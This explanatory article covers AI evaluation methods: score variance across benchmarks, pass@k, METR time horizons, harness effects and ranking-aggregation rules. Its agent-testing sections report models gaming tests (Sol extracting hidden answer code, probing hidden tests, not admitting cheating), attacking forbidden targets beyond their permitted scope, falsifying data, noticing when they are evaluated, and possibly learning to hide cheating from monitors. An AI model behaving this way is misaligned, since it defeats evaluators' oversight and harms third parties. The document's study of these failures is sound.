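|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Combination of model and benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Combination of scaffold and benchmark | 1.5% |
| Combination of model and scaffold | 0.5% |
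| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else, including differences between questions | 77.6% |

The benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in scores, about 33 times as much as the scaffold, mostly because scores are much lower on sycophancy than on BBQ. Such a gap doesn't show that benchmarks disagree about which model is safest. If every model scored exactly 50 points lower on one benchmark than on another, the benchmark would explain a lot of variation, but the ranking would be identical. Differences in ranking depend on the combination of model and benchmark, which explains 1.9% of the variation, slightly more than the 1.5% for models in general.

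The 0.5% for scaffolds is also an average, and some individual effects are large. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst set-ups.

The generalisability coefficient, G, estimates whether a model's average over these benchmarks and scaffolds would hold up with others of the same general kind:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{choice}}}$$

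$\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models that would remain over all such benchmarks and scaffolds, and $\sigma^2_{\text{choice}}$ is the variance that comes from picking these particular ones. A G of 1 means that a different selection would leave the models in the same relative positions, while a G of 0 means that the averages give no information about how the models would compare on another selection.

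Gringras estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ at about 0.00069, or a standard deviation of only 2.6 percentage points between models. G is 0.251, so $\sigma^2_{\text{choice}}$ must be about three times as large, at 0.00206. Using more benchmarks and scaffolds would average out some of this second variance, and the projected G is 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds instead of four of each.

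The 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, mainly because the calculation rests on five models. A single safety score could therefore be anything from worthless to quite reliable. A regulator can't use this result to justify approving a model on one combined score, but the result doesn't show that every such score is useless.

### What changed between February and October

The February post stated much more confidently that model rankings "reverse completely" depending on the benchmark. It gave G as 0.000, but the interval reached 0.752, so the data did not rule out a fairly reliable combined score.

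| Result | February | October |
|---|---|---|
| Scored responses | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Variation explained by benchmark | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Variation explained by scaffold | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| G | 0.000 (0 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0 to 0.879) |
| BBQ, multiple choice | 83.0% | 94.3% |
| BBQ, open-ended | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Map-reduce, effect on average score | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |

The revision leaves out 2,696 responses. Of these, 625 were empty, five had no usable judgement, and 66 from GPT-5.2 were stored with the wrong question. The other 2,000 were sycophancy answers from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro that had been counted as Gemini 3 Pro's.

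These exclusions explain the change in G, because the calculation still gives 0.00 on the data from before the exclusions. Removing the Gemini answers is probably the main reason G changed. Gemini 3 Pro came second of the six models on the other three benchmarks combined, while "Gemini" came last on sycophancy in February with 6.0%. Part of the reversal therefore came from comparing two different models under one name. Removing those 2,000 low scores also raised the sycophancy average from 29.2% to 33.8%, closer to the other benchmarks, which helps explain why the benchmark now accounts for less variation.

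G still depends on how the analysis handles missing scores. The standard calculation needs a score for every combination, so Gringras dropped Gemini from it. A method that allows missing scores keeps Gemini and gives 0.37. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark instead of Gemini gives 0.58. The intervals for all these estimates include zero, so the data are inconclusive whichever method is used.

The gap in the bias result fell from 16.2 points to 4.8 for another reason. Of the ten percentages in the format comparison, only the multiple-choice score for BBQ differs between the two versions. The drop therefore comes from the multiple-choice answers or their scoring, not from the models' open answers. Scoring alone can cause a shift of this size. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it settles on an option, and counting the last option it named, instead of an earlier one, raised its BBQ score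 from 76.7% to 93.0%.

The choice of judge also affected the results. Gringras had preregistered a language model as the judge of refusals, but an early version of the study used a keyword rule. That rule would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. For example, one measure of DeepSeek's caution on borderline requests fell by 14.2 points under the keyword rule but rose by 3.6 under the language model.

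The loss under map-reduce and the changes in opposite directions for Opus and Llama 4 remained after the revision. These are the best-supported results, but they come from a single author who built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, the model that ranked first. Without Opus, the average loss under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 points to 5.6 but remains clear, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant.

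The support for the format result is weaker than it seemed in February. The post cited a preregistered confirmation with 18 checks and no failures, but the revision describes the format comparison as exploratory, and an Opus agent carried out several of the checks. A replication by other people, with software built using a different model, would be more informative than further checks of the same data.

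### One model, one test and three institutes

Researchers who work together also make mistakes in reading off answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama-3.1 405B to see whether they would get the same results.

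One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It doesn't measure safety and is easy for current models, but the institutes wanted to compare their methods, not learn about the model. All three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet their scores differed by more than five points.

| Institute | First result on GSM8K | After correction |
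|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | No change reported |
| United States | 96.4% | No change reported |

After sharing code and reading transcripts together, the teams traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the number of tokens (word fragments) a model could write. If the limit is too low, the text can break off before the answer, and correct reasoning then counts as a failure.

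Gringras ran into both problems. A configuration error limited every call to 1,024 tokens, half of what the preregistered plan allowed for scaffolds, and 519 of the 625 empty responses had hit the limit. In a side experiment, a program that looked for a single capital letter recorded the "I" in "I can determine that" as answer option I. This made two scaffolds appear 48 points apart on the factual questions about AI, and correcting it reduced the gap to 15. Gringras found this error by reading the raw answers, since varying the statistical analysis did not expose it.

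The institutes' second comparison had no such error. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the United Kingdom's. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and refined their instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. The American score is closer to what the model can do with a skilled user, while the lower scores may better reflect what it does for other users. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes therefore suggests reporting the range of results across several prompting methods. The network has since moved on to harder cases. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a third round, which tests AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

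## Tests of AI agents: required success rate, cheating, test software and safeguards

An AI agent that completes a task once may fail the same task on another attempt. In a jailbreak test, the attacker needs only one success, so the any-of-K rate counts a request as broken if any of K attempts produces a harmful answer. But someone who lets an agent pay invoices needs it to succeed every time. How robust an agent looks therefore depends on the success rate the evaluator requires. It also depends on how the evaluator scores cheating, which software connects the agent to the test, and whether the finished product's safeguards are switched on.

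### One success or an unbroken series

In tests of agents, pass@k is the any-of-K rate for completing a task, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ trials succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on every trial, and the trials are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With $p$ at 80% and five trials, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 32.8%. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can run the agent five times and keep whichever version works. Pass^5 matters when nobody checks the results, or when a later success can't undo the damage from a failure.

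The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. In an invented example, agent A has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task, while agent B always succeeds at 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest.

| Invented example | One trial | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

B's failures are also easier to predict, an advantage that neither measure captures. After a few weeks, B's user knows which tasks not to give it, whereas A can fail on any task.

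In practice an evaluator runs $n$ trials, counts $c$ successes, and averages over every group of $k$ trials that could be drawn from them:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in two of ten attempts. By these formulas, its pass@5 is 78% and its pass^5 is zero. The 78% matters more to a defender, because an intruder can usually try again.

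A later AISI test, Zero Energy, simulates a better defended network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Both measures give the same answer here, but a perfect record over 12 runs is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. An agent with a 78% chance of success per run would still have a 5% chance of completing all 12, and its pass^5 would be only 29%.

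A model can also have a high pass@k and still fail many trials. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra has a pass@4 of 99.2% on 262 reverse-engineering challenges, compared with 68.7% for Sol. If all the challenges were equally hard, a 70% success rate per trial would give a pass@4 of 99.2% but a pass^4 of only 24%. The real pass^4 may be much higher, since the challenges differ in difficulty. OpenAI also reports the single-trial rate, which helps readers avoid confusing it with pass@4.

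The same system card gives results from the security company Irregular on ten long hacking tasks. Astra solved nine of them at least once and Sol solved six. Astra's average success rate was 59%, 32 points above Sol's. If each task had the same number of trials, Astra succeeded every time on at most five tasks and Sol on at most two. Astra leads on both published measures, but they don't show which model succeeded every time on more tasks.

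### Time horizons

The nonprofit research group METR (2026) builds the required success rate into its main measure of agents, the time horizon. Skilled people first do the tasks, so that each task has a length in human working time. The suite contains over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR then runs the agent on them and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to task length. One can write such a curve as

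$$\ln\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $\beta$ is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This $h$ is the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading it as the time an agent can keep running. An agent with a horizon of four hours might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

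On METR's original task suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Raising the required success rate by 30 percentage points therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of almost 11. These two figures give a $\beta$ of about 0.41, so the odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles. The curve predicts 60% success on tasks of about 2 hours 25 minutes. Extended to 99% success, it would give a horizon of about seven seconds. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows that a model with a 50% horizon of several hours may be nearly perfectly reliable only on very short tasks.

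The required success rate can change which model ranks higher, because two models' curves of success rate against task length may cross. In an earlier METR report, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, well below that of Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would still have the longer 80% horizon if its odds of success fell by more than about 42% with each doubling of task length. For a given 50% horizon, a steeper decline means more success on shorter tasks.

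An 80% horizon also doesn't mean an 80% chance of repeating a success. The curve is the same whether the agent always solves 80% of the tasks at that length and never solves the rest, like agent B, or has an 80% chance of solving each one, like agent A.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different estimates, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated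 with the same agent software.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Transformer points out that under the standard rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. When cheating counts as success, Sol's figure corresponds to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, although the tasks in the suite take a day at most.

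Horizons can move this far because the success curve declines so slowly as tasks get longer. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, multiplying the odds of success by four at every task length, which would raise a 50% success rate to 80%, would make the 50% horizon almost 11 times longer. Long tasks have the most influence at this end of the scale, so changing the results of a few of them has a large effect.

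None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring what Sol accomplishes within the rules, but it underestimates the model's ability if Sol cheated on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer key as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the runs that involved cheating would be neutral only if cheating were unrelated to task difficulty. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which explains the upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

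METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It adds that prompts and the wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the standard rule might have given a different result with different instructions.

METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This verdict did not depend on the choice of horizon, because METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

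The verdict therefore holds whichever scoring rule is used, but it depends on other evidence, some of which came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A horizon of 270 hours, measured on suitable tasks and without cheating, would have been a strong reason to reconsider the verdict, but METR had no such measurement.

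### How often other models cheat

AISI examined the same problem in its own hacking tests. Those tests require a model to break into things, but only within a stated scope, and AISI counts going outside it or breaking an explicit rule as cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested for this behaviour attempted it. The Decoder gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
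|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because another language model searched the runs for cheating and may have missed some. Asking the models themselves would not have been a good substitute, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

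Sol does not stand out here as it did in METR's tests. It ranks just behind GPT-5.4, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance. AISI reads the transcripts by hand and, to its knowledge, cheating has not inflated any of its published scores, whereas in METR's tests the way cheating was treated determined the score.

On a hacking test, cheating can be hard to distinguish from solving the task. A configuration error in Zero Energy let the Astra models reach protected systems that they should have had to break into. AISI counted the runs as successes and reported the error as a limitation. That seems reasonable, since real intruders also look for misconfigured equipment, but METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment. An evaluator who applied that definition strictly might have scored some of these runs as failures.

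A low cheating rate may mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so overt, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported similar behaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed much less of this behaviour, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Two kinds of test software for ARC-AGI-3

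The software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves can matter as much as the scoring rule. This software, often called a harness, is a scaffold in the sense used for the safety benchmarks above. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline.

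ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (compaction).

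The two best scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, so a comparison at equal effort is fairer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes the score a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. Even without reasoning, the adapter gives a higher score than the Standard harness does at maximum effort. The test also cost less with the adapter at every effort level. At maximum effort, it cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

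OpenAI had argued for such features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in late July, about five weeks before it released Astra. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because its products do.

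ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, which ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to handle. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

The disagreement is about whether memory belongs to the model or to the software around it. OpenAI's comparison with people, who don't forget their plans after every move, is a good argument for its side. The adapter score is also closer to what customers will get if they use Astra through OpenAI's own service. But if each company supplies its own memory features, a higher score may reflect better software instead of a better model. The Standard harness avoids this by testing every model under the same conditions, but it isn't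 perfectly neutral either, since a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness deletes it.

Both numbers are valid answers to different questions, but many reports compared numbers from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra's 99.9% circulated widely next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own coverage. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so Astra is still much better. Even Astra's lowest score with that harness, 17.5%, is more than twice Sol's.

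The claim that Astra is more efficient than people depends more on the harness, because ARC Prize based it on runs with the Provider Adapter. In those runs, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The median covers only people who completed the level. ARC Prize does not conclude from either score that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

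### Bare models and safeguarded products

AI products often add standing instructions, filters and monitoring to a model, and evaluators may switch these off to find out what the model itself would do. AISI did this with Astra before its release and published the results in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that others build on, in 29.2% of simulated runs where the task did not permit it. The rate was 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The classifiers meant to block such activity were off.

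These rates were measured without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so they don't estimate how often the product would attack anyone. AISI says the safeguards are designed to block the behaviour, but that doesn't show how often they succeed. They would have to stop 78% of Astra's completed attacks to bring its rate down to the 6.3% that Sol had without safeguards. They may well stop far more, but finding out would require a test with the classifiers on.

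The instructions also had a large effect. According to the summary of AISI's tests in OpenAI's system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12.0% and the 29.2% come from different publications and may not count the same runs, so it is safer to compare only figures from the same source.

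OpenAI's own test of unauthorised attacks ranks the two models the other way round. OpenAI gave them extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a second, forbidden target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reports a similar result, 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra, and calls Astra its most aligned model. AISI's summary of its own evaluation is that Astra conducts such activity more often than previous OpenAI models.

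| Test without production safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacks a planted forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI: completes an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Safeguards can't explain this reversal, because they were off in both tests. But OpenAI's forbidden targets were two services inside the test environment, while AISI simulated an open internet that the model could apparently reach. AISI also counted only completed attacks, so a more capable model could score higher without trying more often. Capability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI found a higher rate for a range of attack activities, including ones that require little skill. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target its test, but its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the effect may have carried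 over to one situation better than to the other.

The model may also realise that it is being tested, which weakens both tests. Astra often considered in its reasoning that AISI's environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced it. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples at maximum effort, so Apollo considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model in either direction. Several of OpenAI's tests support the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but AISI's result shows that the claim does not hold in every situation.

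OpenAI tested its models on email, purchases and other office tasks with ambiguous instructions, and counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised payments or leaked data. It ran the test with and without a safeguard called a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the model should ask the user for approval. The policy is on by default for users.

| Harmful outcomes | Without policy | With policy |
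|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |

Astra comes first in both columns, but its lead over Sol shrinks from more than fivefold to less than threefold. Sol and Luna change places, though the differences between them are small. The bare test therefore exaggerates how much a customer gains by switching from Sol to Astra. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of leaked data, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Terra's rate with the policy was almost the same, at 4.6%.

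OpenAI also reports a prompt-injection test by Gray Swan on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Without a result for Astra with the safeguards disabled, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the safeguards rather than the model. Sol's 27.0% is higher than the 20.0% in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which used a smaller set of Gray Swan's attacks.

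Which version to test depends on the decision. A company choosing an office assistant should look at results for the product with the settings its employees will use. A government that wants to know how dangerous a model could become needs results for the bare model, because filters can fail and the developer's own staff may work with fewer restrictions. Results on hacking ability also depend on the version tested. OpenAI notes that some of Astra's published cyber results reflect a special access programme rather than the default product, so an ordinary user should not expect the same performance.

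Zero Energy left out some of the target's safeguards as well as the model's. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the simulated company had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to alarms, and that one of Windows' defences was off for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

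## Combined rankings: how weights and voting rules choose the winner

A company choosing an AI office assistant may have a dozen robustness results for each candidate and has to turn them into one choice. Leaderboards also combine several tests into a single ranking. The rule for combining results can decide which model comes first, even if nobody disputes the scores.

### Three models and three tests

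In the invented example below, each score is the percentage of tasks a model still gets right under one kind of disturbance.

| Invented example | Typing errors | Paraphrases | Hidden instructions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 73.3 | 70 |
| Model B | 85 | 72 | 50 | 69.0 | 72 |
| Model C | 40 | 66 | 75 | 60.3 | 66 |

The mean score puts A first, and the median puts B first. Mean win rate is the share of the other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over the tests, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The three tests rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each model therefore comes first, second and third once, and all three tie with a mean win rate of 50%.

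Pairwise majority compares two models at a time, and the one ahead on more tests wins. A beats B on typing errors and hidden instructions. B beats C on typing errors and paraphrases. But C, which has the lowest mean, beats A on paraphrases and hidden instructions. Each model loses to one of the others, so there is no majority winner. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

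Real measurements can produce this pattern. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used results from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project that records the speed and length of answers as well as their accuracy. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects, but only by searching many combinations of models and measures, so this count doesn't show how often a particular combination produces a cycle.

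### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable demands. Applied to benchmarks with at least three models and two tests, the theorem says that no rule based only on the tests' orders can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of orders.
- The result is always a coherent ranking, without cycles.
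- If every test puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two.
- No single test always decides the result.

Pairwise majority gives no coherent ranking when the results form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Mean win rate always gives a ranking, but the order of two models can depend on a third. In one HELM case, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it moved Claude, but not GPT-3.5, down a place on speed, and Claude fell below GPT-3.5 in the new ranking.

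The theorem doesn't apply to the mean score, because the mean uses the size of the gaps as well as the order. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) draws the same distinction between Arrow's setting, which combines rankings, and later work by the economist Amartya Sen, which combines numerical values. But anyone who uses the mean has to assume that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another. In the invented example, A finishes ahead of B mainly because its 20-point lead on hidden instructions outweighs B's 12-point lead on paraphrases.

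An evaluator might try to fix this by rescaling each test so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, but rescaling brings back the dependence on other models. With all three models included, B wins with a mean of 0.63, ahead of A with 0.60 and C with 0.50. If C is removed and the tests are rescaled, A beats B by 0.67 to 0.33, so the winner changes even though C was in last place.

### Random weights on a leaderboard

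*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measured how much weights matter on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, using the scores of 4,576 models on six benchmarks. It drew 10,000 random sets of weights, with every combination equally likely. The model that leads under equal weights lost first place in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models ranked first in at least one trial.

Some of these weightings would be hard to defend, since a single benchmark gets more than half of the total weight in about 19% of such draws. Sha and Zhao also tried weights that usually stay within about five percentage points of equal shares, and the leader still changed in 12% of trials. With very uneven weights, it changed in 63%.

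MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, ranks models almost exactly as a reasoning test called BBH does (a correlation of 0.96). Removing MMLU-Pro from the combined ranking still dropped the leader to fourth place, though nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after was 0.946. Tau can stay this high when the leader changes because it gives every pair of models equal weight. A tau of 0.946 means that roughly 280,000 of about 10.5 million pairs changed order, and only three pairs have to change for the leader to end up fourth.

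Removing a near-duplicate benchmark also changes the weights. MMLU-Pro and BBH together made up a third of the original score, but with MMLU-Pro removed, BBH makes up a fifth. A model that is good at whatever both tests measure therefore loses part of its advantage.

The six benchmarks test skills such as mathematics and following instructions, not resistance to attack. The result shows that changing the weights can change which model ranks first, but a robustness leaderboard might be more or less sensitive to them. The paper is a preprint with placeholder numbers in its reference list, so its figures need to be checked independently.

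Other leaderboards vary in how much their top places depend on weights. *What Comes Next?* (2026) compares 32 systems that continue stories in text, pictures and speech. When the weights were drawn at random 10,000 times, with no weight more than four times any other, the original winner stayed first in 78.88% of draws. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how models adapt their tone to a prompt, the same four models lead under every combined score, but the order of the top three depends on the weights, so the paper does not claim a winner. The ranking in *FinTrace* (2026), a test of financial tasks, is more stable. Its top three models were the same under every rule tried, and tau never fell below 0.974.

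### When majority voting gives a coherent ranking

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, but real tests may produce only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns of rankings for which majority rule is guaranteed to give a coherent ranking and meet Arrow's other conditions. The first two patterns require an odd number of measures.

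- Single-peaked: the models fit on a line so that each measure has one favourite, and models rank lower the further they are from it in either direction.
- Group-separable: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each measure ranks one whole group above the other. Different measures may prefer different groups.
- Near-consensus: any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

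The invented example is not single-peaked, because each of its three models comes last on one test. In single-peaked rankings, the model in the middle of the line never comes last. The rankings of three OpenAI models on questions about ageing are single-peaked. A later version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an earlier GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The earlier GPT-4 was never last, and it beat each of the others on two of the three measures.

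Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 groups of three to nine models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, ranking the models by accuracy, running time and answer length. Majority voting across these three measures gave a consistent order in 3,825 of the 4,731 combinations of group and subject, or 81%. This is weak evidence of structure, because random rankings would have given a consistent order in about 80% to 83% of cases for groups of these sizes. Sixty of the groups have only three or four models, and small groups rarely produce cycles.

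Cycles almost disappear when measures overlap. With two versions of accuracy and one measure of efficiency, 99.94% of the orders were consistent. But the two nearly identical accuracy measures can outvote efficiency almost every time, so the combined ranking may mostly reflect accuracy.

Another of their datasets, PMLB, compares six classifiers on accuracy, robustness to altered inputs and robustness to altered labels. The majority order was consistent on 51 of 63 datasets (81%), whereas random orders of six models would be consistent less than 68% of the time. On 60 datasets, one classifier beat all the others. A majority winner can therefore exist even when the rest of the ranking contains a cycle.

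Small changes in running time rarely changed the winner on MMLU. The table shows how many of the 3,825 configurations with a consistent order kept their result under every change within the stated limit.

| Largest change in each model's running time | Same winner | Same complete ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.2% | 95.7% |
| 5% | 92.4% | 80.9% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 67.3% |

A 10% difference in running times could change the winner in about one case in seven, and running times may differ by more than that between servers. The choice of questions also affected the winner. When Gordienko and colleagues randomly resampled the questions and recalculated all three measures, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average.

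When no consistent order exists, they recommend reporting the model that beats all the others, if there is one. Otherwise they suggest a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. In the invented example, the shortlist contains all three models, so the buyer still has to decide which disturbance matters most.

### How many datasets it takes to rig a ranking

A developer can cheat on a leaderboard by training a model on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many datasets a developer would need to train on to put a chosen model first. It assumes the model would then score 100% on those datasets and the same as before on the rest. The paper repeats the calculation for each of 22 models on 57 MMLU subjects and each of 4,507 models on 24 BBH tasks.

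The table gives the median over all models. Each normalised figure is the number of datasets divided by a reference value for how much the model can usefully improve under that rule.

| Rule | MMLU subjects needed | BBH tasks needed | Normalised, MMLU | Normalised, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
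| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Mean win rate is the hardest to rig in all four columns. Under the mean score, a jump from 30% to 100% on one dataset counts in full, so a few large gains can make up for a deficit elsewhere. Under mean win rate, the most a model can gain on any one dataset is to overtake all its competitors there. Under pairwise majority, a model that comes first on half of the datasets cannot lose a pairwise comparison, so a developer would never need to come first on more than 29 subjects or 12 tasks to rig the ranking.

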